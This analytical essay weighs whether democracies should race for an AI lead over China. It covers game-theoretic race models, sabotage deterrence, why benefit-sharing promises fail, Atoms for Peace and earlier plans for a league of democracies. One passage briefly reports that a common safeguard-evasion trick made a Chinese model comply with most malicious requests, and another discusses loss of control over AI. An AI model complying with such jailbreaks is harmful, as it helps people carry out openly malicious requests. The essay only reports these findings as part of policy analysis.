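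Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams usually make things worse. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams that know each other's strength and 75% for three. That matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold every place in the top ten of the December ranking, so the leader's nearest rival is another American company. A longer lead over China would not widen the gap between those two companies. It would help only if the American companies also agreed to slow down together, as Amodei's pacing plan proposes.

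The model assumes the gap, so it can show that having a lead is useful but not that trying to get one is wise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why it matters how a coalition gets its lead. It describes developers as safe as long as their most capable AI stays within the range they know how to handle. Safety research extends that range, but racing leaves researchers less time at each level of capability, so developers are more likely to build AI they can't handle. On this account, a coalition that gets ahead by "scaling quickly" loses time for safety work. Slowing the rival through chip controls seems safer, since the leader need not change its own pace, though the rival may well become more hostile.

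### Is it a suicide race?

Tegmark rejects Armstrong and his co-authors' assumption that a careful team can always make its work safer by going more slowly. In *The Hopium Wars* he calls the contest a "suicide race". Unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, a suicide race makes both sides lose massively when either one crosses the finish line. He relies on two premises: that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners, and that people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it.

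The claim that China will respond in kind is partly right. Chinese companies do have the ambition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a critic of a moratorium who points to a roadmap to superintelligence that Alibaba's chief executive announced with more than $53 billion of investment. But China is not only reacting to American strategy. Beijing began its big programmes for the chip industry years before Washington restricted chip sales, so China might well keep going if the United States stopped. Its goal may also be somewhat different. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions evidence that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the best model.

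China also lacks the chips to match American spending on compute, but a team that can't match the leader's speed can still save time by skimping on precautions. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic takes this as a reason to keep Chinese labs behind, while Tegmark could take it as a sign of how a rival behaves under competitive pressure. The figures don't show which of them is right, since the labs may have had weak safeguards for reasons unrelated to competition.

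The claim about control has held up better. Tegmark wrote in 2024 that researchers mostly trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things, and he challenged companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. AI development has since sped up. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1%. By September 2026 even Amodei wanted more time for safety work.

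That supports the view that AI control lags behind AI capabilities, but not the stronger view that it can't catch up. If one more year of safety work were enough, a country with a one-year lead could spend that year on safety and still finish first, and the race would not be suicidal for that country. Tegmark considers a solution in time highly unlikely. He would therefore require AGI to meet a numerical safety standard before anyone may build it, much as regulators require a jet engine to fail less than once in a million hours.

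### Would both sides rather hold back?

Many supporters of a lead accept that racing is dangerous but think it is unavoidable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) tries to refute them using their own assumptions. It assumes, as Aschenbrenner does, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival government would then have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The builder could avoid that danger in only three cases. If the rival did not understand the military advantage, the United States would have no reason to race. If the rival did not know about the project, it would not attack, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. If the rival thought it could still win, it would have to be close behind, and the United States would not have the safety margin that supporters want.

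Loss of control is also more likely under the same assumptions. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve too fast for anyone else to follow, which leaves its builders the least time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controls such a system could overpower the builder's own democracy.

This argument is strong against Aschenbrenner but weaker against Anthropic, which describes a long contest with no definite end. If the advantage comes gradually, a rival has less reason to attack, but coming second is also less terrible, so large risks to come first are harder to justify.

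Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

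Abraham and her colleagues at RAND worked out what determines which of those two games the countries are playing. In their model, two equal countries each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. Arriving first is worth *A* and arriving second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

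Say that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The table shows what one country can expect.

| | Rival keeps baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps baseline pace | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| Country accelerates | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival holds back, a country that accelerates gains 20 and loses *c*. When *c* is below 20, both countries accelerate, even though both would usually do better if neither did. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. When *c* is above 20, restraint by both sides becomes stable. But if the rival accelerates (the right-hand column), accelerating is better by 20 however large *c* is, because the rival has already exposed everyone to the danger. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one, and each side still has to be able to check what the other is doing.

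Abraham and colleagues also model the countries choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. In this version, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and a cautious pace brings good returns in the meantime. Both conditions look hard to meet in late 2026, with progress speeding up and customers paying for the newest models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that companies often keep their best models private for a while, and that a longer delay before release makes cheating on a pacing deal more attractive, because the cheater can get further ahead before anyone notices.

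The RAND model gives both countries an equal start, so it is little help in judging the effects of a lead. Roussel and colleagues include a lead in their model. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad a catastrophe has to be before each side would rather pause. The temptation to sprint is greatest near parity, which again supports Anthropic. But a wide gap can produce what they call "subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Since a lead can make the laggard more reckless even as it makes the leader more careful, the leader is safer overall only if the laggard is too far behind to build anything dangerous during the pause.

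### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built *Superintelligence Strategy* around this possibility, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to the summary in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage from its rivals, which could escalate from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If all states expect this, it should deter them from trying for a decisive lead.

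Threatening to attack a rival's AI projects has a serious practical problem. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Spies would struggle to report a rival's progress reliably enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. A country that thought it could finish building superintelligence before being attacked would have a reason to hurry.

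Even a threat too weak to deter a race can start a war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models a single round between the United States and China. Both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but in the stable outcome each sabotages the other. Bauschard points to a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". Most of the coalition's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so an attack there would also destroy much of the lead.

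In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to survive whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would do this by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy borrows from the Cold War, when similar measures helped to stabilise the nuclear rivalry.

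In Armstrong's terms, a country that can survive coming second has less enmity, so the leader can take more care. Better defences could therefore provide some of the benefits that supporters expect from a lead, and other countries would find defences less threatening than a lead. But they would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the strategy doesn't require anyone to slow down.

### Loss of control or lasting autocracy

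A disagreement about which disaster to fear more underlies all these models. A reader who replied to *The Hopium Wars* made this point, suspecting that Amodei puts the chance of AI-driven catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and the chance of more or less permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. People who worry most about AI itself tend to think catastrophe is the more likely of the two. The figures are a stranger's guesses about Amodei's views, but a difference like this would explain how two people can agree that a race is dangerous and disagree about whether to run it.

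In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. A believable agreement could change that decision by lowering the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%.

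Treating human extinction and autocracy as equally bad is a large assumption. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Extinction is permanent, whereas autocracies have so far always been open to revolt, defection or a change of heart at the top. If Anthropic is right that AI could replace human enforcers, those ways out might close, and the difference between the two outcomes would be much smaller.

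Neither probability is well known. In surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, 38% to 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The evidence on lasting autocracy is indirect. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. This is strong evidence that a government would use AI for repression, but weaker evidence that AI could keep it in power forever.

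A rough calculation shows how much depends on these judgements. Suppose losing control counts as a loss of 1 and lasting autocracy as a loss of *a*. Suppose also that a race brings a 20% chance of losing control and, if control holds, a 20% chance that an autocracy wins. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.16*a*. If an agreement to hold back cuts the first chance to 5% but raises the second to 40%, because an autocracy might cheat, the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.38*a*. Racing is then the better choice for anyone who thinks lasting autocracy is more than about 68% as bad as losing control.

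Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the answer. If the race has a 30% chance of ending in loss of control, racing makes sense only for someone who thinks autocracy is at least slightly worse than losing control. If inspections cut the chance of successful cheating from 40% to 20%, and the race is no more dangerous than in the original case, autocracy would have to be at least five times as bad as losing control for racing to make sense.

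## Why would other states accept the offer, and would it be kept?

Holding back together can be safer than racing, but only if both sides keep their word. The coalition's offer to outsiders has the same weakness, made worse because an outsider would give up its frontier AI programme at the start but receive the benefits over decades.

### What would change hands

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of benefit the leading AI states could share: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. Access is probably the easiest to give, since companies already sell it and governments could subsidise it. In early 2025, a month's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18, roughly 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling, but about a third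 of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, so some countries need cables and electricity first.

Compute is more flexible, because a country can use it to train a local model or run a foreign one. Money could come as aid, a share of company profits, or dividends from an international fund. Amodei's 2026 plan adds help with cyberdefence and quicker access to AI-designed medicines, at least for members.

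In return, an outsider would stop its most ambitious AI projects or put them under common safety rules, and it would keep chips and models away from states that had not joined. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests three ways to check on members: inspectors from an international body, reviews by other members, and the intelligence services of the most powerful members. A state that cheated could lose access to advanced chips and models.

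Outsiders would find it harder to check on the coalition. They could count the money and chips they received, but they might not know whether the coalition was keeping a much better model for itself. If the coalition broke its word, they could not punish it by cutting it off, since it would hold nearly everything worth having.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot make a binding promise not to use that power later.

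Suppose a rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on. Even if it offered its rival everything in dispute this year, from next year it would leave the rival a fifth at most, because the rival could expect no more than that from fighting. A war now gives the rival a 70% chance of keeping everything for good, so it may well attack. It could do so even if neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

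The problem also arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. An outsider that gives up its AI programme will likewise have less to bargain with next time.

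In a hypothetical example, an outsider's AI programme would be worth $12 billion a year to it for five years, or $60 billion in all. The programme would also do the coalition $30 billion of harm a year by narrowing the coalition's lead. The coalition offers the outsider $15 billion a year to stop. If both sides keep the deal for the five years, the outsider gets $75 billion instead of $60 billion, and the coalition pays $75 billion to avoid $150 billion of harm.

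If the coalition pays an outside state only because that state could restart its AI programme, its reason to pay weakens each year after the programme stops. The researchers leave, the chips age and the frontier moves on, so a restart becomes less of a worry.

| Year | Value to the coalition of another year's restraint ($bn) | Promised payment ($bn) | Payment it has reason to make ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
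| 1 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | | 75 | 45 |

An outsider that anticipates this expects $45 billion, which is less than its own programme is worth, so it keeps building, even though both sides would have preferred a deal. The figures are invented, but the faster the lead grows, the sooner the coalition loses its reason to pay. A democracies-first strategy therefore makes its own offer less believable if it gains a lead.

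The coalition might keep paying anyway, out of decency or concern for its reputation, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives reasons why an outsider might not count on that. A penalty that looks large today could seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Governments also change, and so do the aims of the people in them. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the voters gain from it. The paper is about a narrower promise, that the United States would not use AI to threaten another state's survival, but the same doubts apply to a promise to pay.

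They are more hopeful when the outsider is unsure how far ahead the leader will get. If the outsider expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then. In the example, the outsider would accept if it saw a better-than-even chance that the lead would stop growing and the coalition would pay in full.

### What would make the promise believable

The coalition could pay some of the money in advance. An extra $20 billion at the start would bring the outsider's expected total to $65 billion, enough to make stopping worthwhile, and would still cost the coalition much less than the harm it avoids. But the outsider could take the money and keep building. The coalition could reduce that risk by paying for each batch of chips the outsider puts under inspection. Fearon notes that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only if the states cannot divide the territory finely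 enough to avoid a sudden jump in one side's strength. Inspecting the chips in batches would take longer, though, and the outsider would remain a competitor until the last batch.

Unlike yearly payments, shares in AI companies become more valuable as the coalition's lead grows. Dennis and colleagues describe a fund, run by a group of governments, that would buy such shares and distribute the dividends internationally. The coalition would lose part of its profits over the long term. States outside the coalition would still run some risk, since a government with power over the companies could freeze the shares or tax the dividends away.

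Chips on an outsider's own soil are harder to take back than cloud access. Dennis and colleagues count the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as an advantage of cloud computing, but that ability is what worries a recipient. Handing over chips moves the risk to the coalition. The chips could be smuggled, and O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. The chips also protect the recipient for only a few years, until newer ones far outperform them.

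A treaty would let outsiders point to a breach and would make the breach more embarrassing, but it would also somewhat limit the coalition's freedom of action. It could not force anyone to pay. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 donors exceeded it in 2023. Outsiders would also remember agreements that the United States has abandoned.

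A vote in the institution that allocates the benefits would be worth more, provided the institution itself held the shares or controlled the chips. The coalition could not then cut off one country without persuading other voting states, and it would have to accept that states outside the coalition might vote to help a country it wanted to punish. If the institution only divided whatever the coalition chose to give each year, a vote would be worth little.

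All of these devices require the coalition to give up some of its power, and the strongest ones require it to give up the most. A coalition therefore cannot easily keep a decisive lead and also make a promise that outsiders have good reason to believe. Fearon describes an older version of this trade in classical European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack it.

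### Atoms for Peace

Amodei and O'Keefe both take Atoms for Peace as a model. In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower did not ask the recipients to renounce weapons. He wanted both the United States and the Soviet Union to contribute from their stockpiles, and he thought the plan could begin before anyone had agreed on worldwide inspections.

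The Soviet Union declined, and the shared stockpile was never created, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*. Eisenhower kept the name Atoms for Peace for a programme of nuclear trade and aid. The US Department of Energy lists agreements with dozens of countries, training for scientists and engineers, and gifts of technical libraries. The United States also paid for research reactors abroad. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission history includes Soviet advances in nuclear weapons and commercial competition from Britain and Canada among the motives. Because recipients could find another supplier, the United States had a continuing reason to be generous.

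The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into an explicit exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members agreed to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) reports that 191 states have joined. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban makes a similar offer by supporting peaceful chemistry in its member states.

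The benefits were not the only reason the nuclear treaty succeeded. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux's argument that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. Article IV of the treaty sets no amounts, dates or penalties, and O'Keefe writes that some in the Global South feel international programmes of this kind have fallen short of their aims.

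India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is the best-known case of a state using civilian nuclear aid to build an explosive. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, and in 1956 the United States agreed to provide heavy water for it. India promised to use the water for peaceful research. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not consider any nuclear explosive peaceful, whatever its purpose. On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device and called it peaceful. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) traces the device's plutonium to spent fuel from CIRUS.

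Schneider (1974) concluded in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a US diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, that the two governments read the 1956 agreement differently. Schneider found no deceit in India's public statements, because officials had said only that they were studying such explosions. The test still surprised Washington. Burr writes in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* that American policymakers had given the Indian programme a fairly low priority.

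Criticism of Atoms for Peace grew after the test, and again in 1991, when Iraq's secret weapons project came to light (Hymans 2023). *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help, even in training scientists, were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), however, found that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb, because the programmes attract monitoring and give a state more to lose from sanctions.

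Both findings could be right, since Fuhrmann counts agreements to give help and Miller looks at energy programmes. Help spreads skills, while a national power industry makes a country easier to watch and punish. In a related study, Fuhrmann found that democratic suppliers favoured other democracies, but democratic government was no safeguard in India's case. India was a democracy both when it received the reactor and when it tested the device.

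This history suggests that many states would accept the AI offer and some would later quarrel with the coalition over what it allowed. "Civilian AI" may be even harder to define than a peaceful explosion, because frontier models are general-purpose. The coalition's leverage would depend on its share of the market. According to a Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's work, the United States has lost influence over proliferation as its nuclear industry has declined. Chinese open-weight models could weaken the coalition's influence in the same way.

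AI access and reactors differ in which side of the deal can more easily cheat. Canada could not easily take back a working reactor, so it bore much of the risk as the supplier. An AI company can cut off a foreign customer in minutes, so offering access is safer for the supplier, but the customer has less assurance that the access will last.

The threat to build a bomb keeps its value because even an old design can destroy a city. In a book on nuclear bargaining, Spaniel argues that states can strike credible deals that give a rising rival concessions for not building nuclear weapons. A state several years behind in AI may have no comparable threat. It would also give up more by accepting a deal, since, as O'Keefe points out, AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

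### Most outsiders could never build, but China could

Most countries could not afford to build frontier AI anyway, so the coalition has little reason to pay them not to. But they can offer to refuse to host data centres for Chinese labs, catch smugglers and enforce safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares safety enforcement with biosafety, where failures in poorer countries endanger rich ones, so the rich have a reason to share benefits in return for better safeguards. This bargaining power may last longer than a threat to build, because misuse becomes more dangerous as models improve.

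These countries can also turn to China. Its Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits as one of its three principles, and a US partnership for developing countries has pledged $100 million. Competition from Chinese AI gives Washington a reason to make good offers and honor them, as competition from British and Canadian reactors did in the 1950s. If American AI pushed Chinese suppliers out of most markets, as Anthropic hopes, Washington would lose much of that reason. A poor country would do well to secure its shares, chips or votes before then.

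China's own programme is worth far more to it than any likely payment, and sharing better technology with China could backfire. Dennis and colleagues point to models of competition in which sharing narrows the gap and tempts the lagging country to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. China would care more about whether an American lead threatened its survival. According to Patell and Guest, it is hardest to reassure China about this when the United States is certain to gain powerful new capabilities alone.

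A pact of mutual restraint needs less trust. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in data centres they had audited. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that any such deal must leave each country time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. China would have to keep enough chips and researchers to respond, so its threat to resume would not weaken as the outsider's does in the example.

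*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could make a deal first, then each bring in its allies to form a wider system of restraint. Amodei would reverse the order and leave China until last, when its threat to resume building would give it the least bargaining power. If China's leaders expect that, they have good reason to keep building now.

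## What became of earlier plans for a league of democracies?

Amodei wants democracies to settle matters among themselves before they turn to anyone else. Americans have proposed versions of this idea since 1939, usually after losing patience with an organisation that admitted every kind of government.

Clarence Streit, who had covered the League of Nations for the New York Times, proposed in *Union Now* (1939) that fifteen democracies, including the United States, Britain and France, form a federation with a common citizenship, army and currency, and free trade among its members. He thought the union would be too strong for any dictatorship to attack, and that other countries could join later. George Orwell objected in a review that Britain and France ruled hundreds of millions of colonial subjects, whom Streit had left out of his count of free peoples. The book won a large following, but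 no government adopted the plan.

### The Community of Democracies

In June 2000 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, and Bronisław Geremek, Poland's foreign minister, brought ministers from more than 100 countries to Warsaw to found the Community of Democracies. Its Warsaw Declaration endorsed impartial courts, independent election authorities and civilian control of the military. Members promised to help one another resist coups and to support democracy together at the United Nations. Although the Community had no troops or trade benefits to offer, France, which suspected it would become an American-led bloc, declined to sign.

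Piccone, who had worked on the Community for over eight years, concludes in *Democracies* (2008), a Brookings Institution paper, that it had "little to show for the effort". The Community did give early backing to a UN fund for democracy projects, which had raised more than $95 million by 2008. Of that, $10 million came from Qatar, which the Community was by then no longer inviting to its meetings. The Community also sent missions to advise new democratic governments in Timor-Leste and Georgia.

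But the Community rarely criticised anyone. When Burma's junta attacked the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi, the Community's steering group condemned the attack in a statement that closely followed one by Burma's neighbours, few of which were known for their commitment to democracy. One or two members blocked any statement on Zimbabwe or on the war between Russia and Georgia. The group could not even agree to praise the Democratic Republic of Congo for holding elections, partly because South Africa objected.

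### Concert and league, 2006 to 2008

The next plans for a league of democracies were a response to the UN Security Council's failure to stop the killing in Darfur and the US invasion of Iraq without the Council's approval. American liberals wanted a league that would keep their country working with its allies, while neoconservatives wanted one that could act when Russia or China used a veto.

Ikenberry and Slaughter (2006), in *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law*, the final report of the Princeton Project on National Security, drafted a charter for a "Concert of Democracies". A state would join by making four pledges:

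- never to use force, or plan to use it, against another member
- to hold free, fair, multiparty elections at regular intervals
- to guarantee civil and political rights that an independent judiciary can enforce
- to accept the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries may step in when a state fails to protect its people from mass killing and similar disasters.

Ikenberry and Slaughter preferred that states make pledges rather than label one another. But the charter's eight articles include no way to judge whether a member has kept its pledges or to expel one that hasn't.

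The Concert would have had no authority over the use of force at first. If reform of the Security Council had failed by the end of the decade, two further articles would have let two-thirds of the members approve military action, with no vetoes. Members would still have had to ask the UN first. Ikenberry and Slaughter also wanted the United States to sustain the "military predominance of liberal democracies", which they thought would prevent a return to great-power rivalry. Amodei's 2024 plan seeks much the same predominance through AI.

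Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay (2007), two former White House officials, wanted a group with stricter membership rules and more to do. In *Democracies of the World, Unite*, they blamed the Community's weakness on its invitation list, which at first included Egypt, Qatar and Azerbaijan. They would admit only countries with regular competitive elections, legally guaranteed rights and democratic habits so deep that a return to autocracy was practically unthinkable. They counted about 60 such countries, including Botswana, India, Israel, Peru and the Philippines.

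Daalder and Lindsay's Concert of Democracies would have a secretariat, a budget and regular summits. It would coordinate intelligence and military deployments, and might eventually develop a common military doctrine like NATO's. Members would also remove tariffs on one another's goods, so that being a democracy brought an economic benefit. They set out no voting rule for the use of force, but denied that force needs UN approval to be legitimate. They argued that legitimacy comes from the people, so a government that does not represent its own people should not have an equal say in conferring it.

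Senator John McCain, soon to be the Republican candidate for president, made the idea famous. McCain (2007), in *Address at the Hoover Institution on U.S. Foreign Policy*, proposed a "League of Democracies" that "could act where the UN fails to act", put pressure on Burma and Zimbabwe, impose sanctions on Iran and give members open access to one another's markets. He did not say whether the League could go to war without the Security Council's approval, or how it would make decisions. By 2008 he spoke of more than 100 member countries, at least 40 more than Daalder and Lindsay would have admitted. He promised to call a summit in his first year as president.

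### The objections and the replies

Thomas Carothers, an American scholar who had spent two decades working on democracy promotion, rejected the assumption that democracies share enough interests to work together on a wide range of global problems in *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (2008). He added in *An Unwanted League* (2008) that a country's region, economy, history and religion also shape its foreign policy, often more than its political system does.

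Daalder and Lindsay had faced the same doubt from other critics a year earlier, in a debate that their magazine printed as *Democracies of the World, Unite* (Haig, Primakov and colleagues, 2007). They replied that every group of countries disagrees, but democracies disagree less than most because a shared commitment to the rule of law lets them trust one another. NATO, which they had earlier cited as a regional concert of democracies, is a weaker example than it looks, because Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and fear of the Soviet Union did much to hold the members together. Haig, who had commanded NATO's forces, pointed out that although its members all wanted to keep the Taliban out of Afghanistan, they could barely find another 2,000 to 3,000 troops.

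The Community's record also favours Carothers. South Africa, a real democracy with a seat on the steering group, voted against UN sanctions on Zimbabwe's rulers in 2008, as Good Authority's *Theory Politics and the League of Democracies* noted. If lax admission had been the main problem, autocracies should have done most of the blocking. *The Dangers of Democratic Delusions* (Mahbubani 2009) explains that sanctions might have produced a failed state on South Africa's border, and that South Africans would have suffered the consequences. India gave up on isolating Myanmar's generals for a similar reason, fearing that they would become clients of China.

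Carothers also thought that, after Iraq and Guantánamo, people abroad would see any league as an American instrument. Ikenberry and Slaughter argued instead, in *Democracies must work in concert*, that a Concert would restrain the United States, because American voters would have taken more notice if fellow democracies had formally opposed the invasion of Iraq. At a public debate that year, Daalder similarly argued that a league could "socialise" American foreign policy, according to Inter Press Service.

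This argument has some merit, but France and Germany loudly opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq and did not stop it. Tod Lindberg, who advised McCain's campaign and supported a league, did not expect the United States to give way if other members outvoted it. In the magazine debate, he attributed this to Americans' deep scepticism that a procedure can settle questions of right and wrong. A league that could not bind its strongest member would be useful mainly as a place to hear objections.

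The use of force was an even harder question. James Traub, a journalist who had written a book about the UN, noted that Daalder and Lindsay's Concert would have only one member in the Middle East, Israel, and would intervene almost entirely in countries that did not belong to it. Robert Kagan, a neoconservative writer, answered in *The Case for a League of Democracies* (2008) that NATO had already done this in Kosovo when the Security Council was deadlocked. He argued that a league including India, Brazil and Japan would have more legitimacy than NATO had. That holds only if those countries wanted to join and were willing to approve such interventions. Mahbubani answered that the US Congress and the British Parliament had both endorsed the Iraq war, yet most of the world thought it illegitimate.

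Several critics expected a league to push China and Russia together. Shashi Tharoor, an Indian former UN official, warned in *McCain's League Would Cause Only Division* (Arab News) that a rival league of autocracies could form. Kagan thought the ideological contest had already begun, and Daalder and Lindsay thought China would keep cooperating where it saw an advantage.

Later events partly support them. No league was formed, and the autocracies drew closer anyway. *The Illiberal International*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, describes governments from Moscow to Caracas sharing military intelligence, evading sanctions together and protecting one another at the UN. A league might have made things worse.

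Membership was also disputed. Yevgeny Primakov, a former Russian prime minister, asked who would decide which countries could join. Bruce Jentleson, a political scientist who had advised Al Gore, asked what would happen to Thailand, a plausible member until its army took over in 2006. Kagan found objections about membership odd coming from Europeans, since the European Union examines every applicant's democracy in detail, and suggested that the league use the EU's admissions form. Daalder and Lindsay added that members would fear losing their privileges if they became less democratic.

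The EU's experience with Hungary has since tested that last claim. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary's government weakened the courts and the press for more than a decade without losing its vote in the EU, because suspending a member's vote requires all the other members to agree first. The EU had more effect when it froze billions of euros in payments. None of the proposed leagues would have had comparable funds to withhold.

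### Who wanted to join?

Support outside the United States came mainly from a few Europeans. Kagan named Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, who had suggested his own "alliance of democracies." McCain told reporters he had discussed the League with President Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Brown of Britain, according to 6abc, but neither government adopted it. Kagan conceded that some Europeans disliked the plan because a worldwide league would make Europe less central.

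Mahbubani, a former Singaporean ambassador to the UN, reported little enthusiasm in India and almost no support from any non-Western democracy. Tharoor doubted that India or France would join if it meant alienating neighbours and trading partners. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2008) said it was impossible to imagine India or Brazil taking part. Brookings' *A League of Democracies* asked why India, Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey, Mexico, Indonesia or Japan would join a body sure to cause tension with some of their closest partners.

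These are commentators' judgements, and official refusals would be better evidence. Still, Daalder and Lindsay had wanted Brazil, Germany, India and Japan to lead the project so that it would not look American, and none of the four volunteered.

The plan's supporters were backing away from it before the election. Piccone reports that in 2008 Ikenberry and Slaughter recommended enlarging the G-8, the club of leading industrial powers, to sixteen members, including China and Egypt. Daalder now wanted to build on the existing Community of Democracies. Kupchan (2008), in *Minor League, Major Problems*, advised the next president to invest in partnerships with rising autocracies such as China, Russia and the Gulf states.

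McCain lost the election in November. Ten days later the leaders of the G20, including China and Saudi Arabia, met in Washington to deal with the financial crisis, which democracies could not have managed alone.

### Smaller clubs and larger summits

Haig pointed out in 2007 that a bigger coalition has more trouble getting anything done, while a smaller one has more trouble gathering enough resources. Later attempts included both large and small coalitions.

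In 2020 the British government suggested a "D-10" of democracies, made up of the G7 plus Australia, India and South Korea. Its purpose was much narrower than that of McCain's League. Britain wanted other suppliers of 5G network equipment so that it could stop relying on Huawei. In 2021 Britain invited the three extra countries, along with South Africa, to the G7 summit in Cornwall, but the ten never became a standing group.

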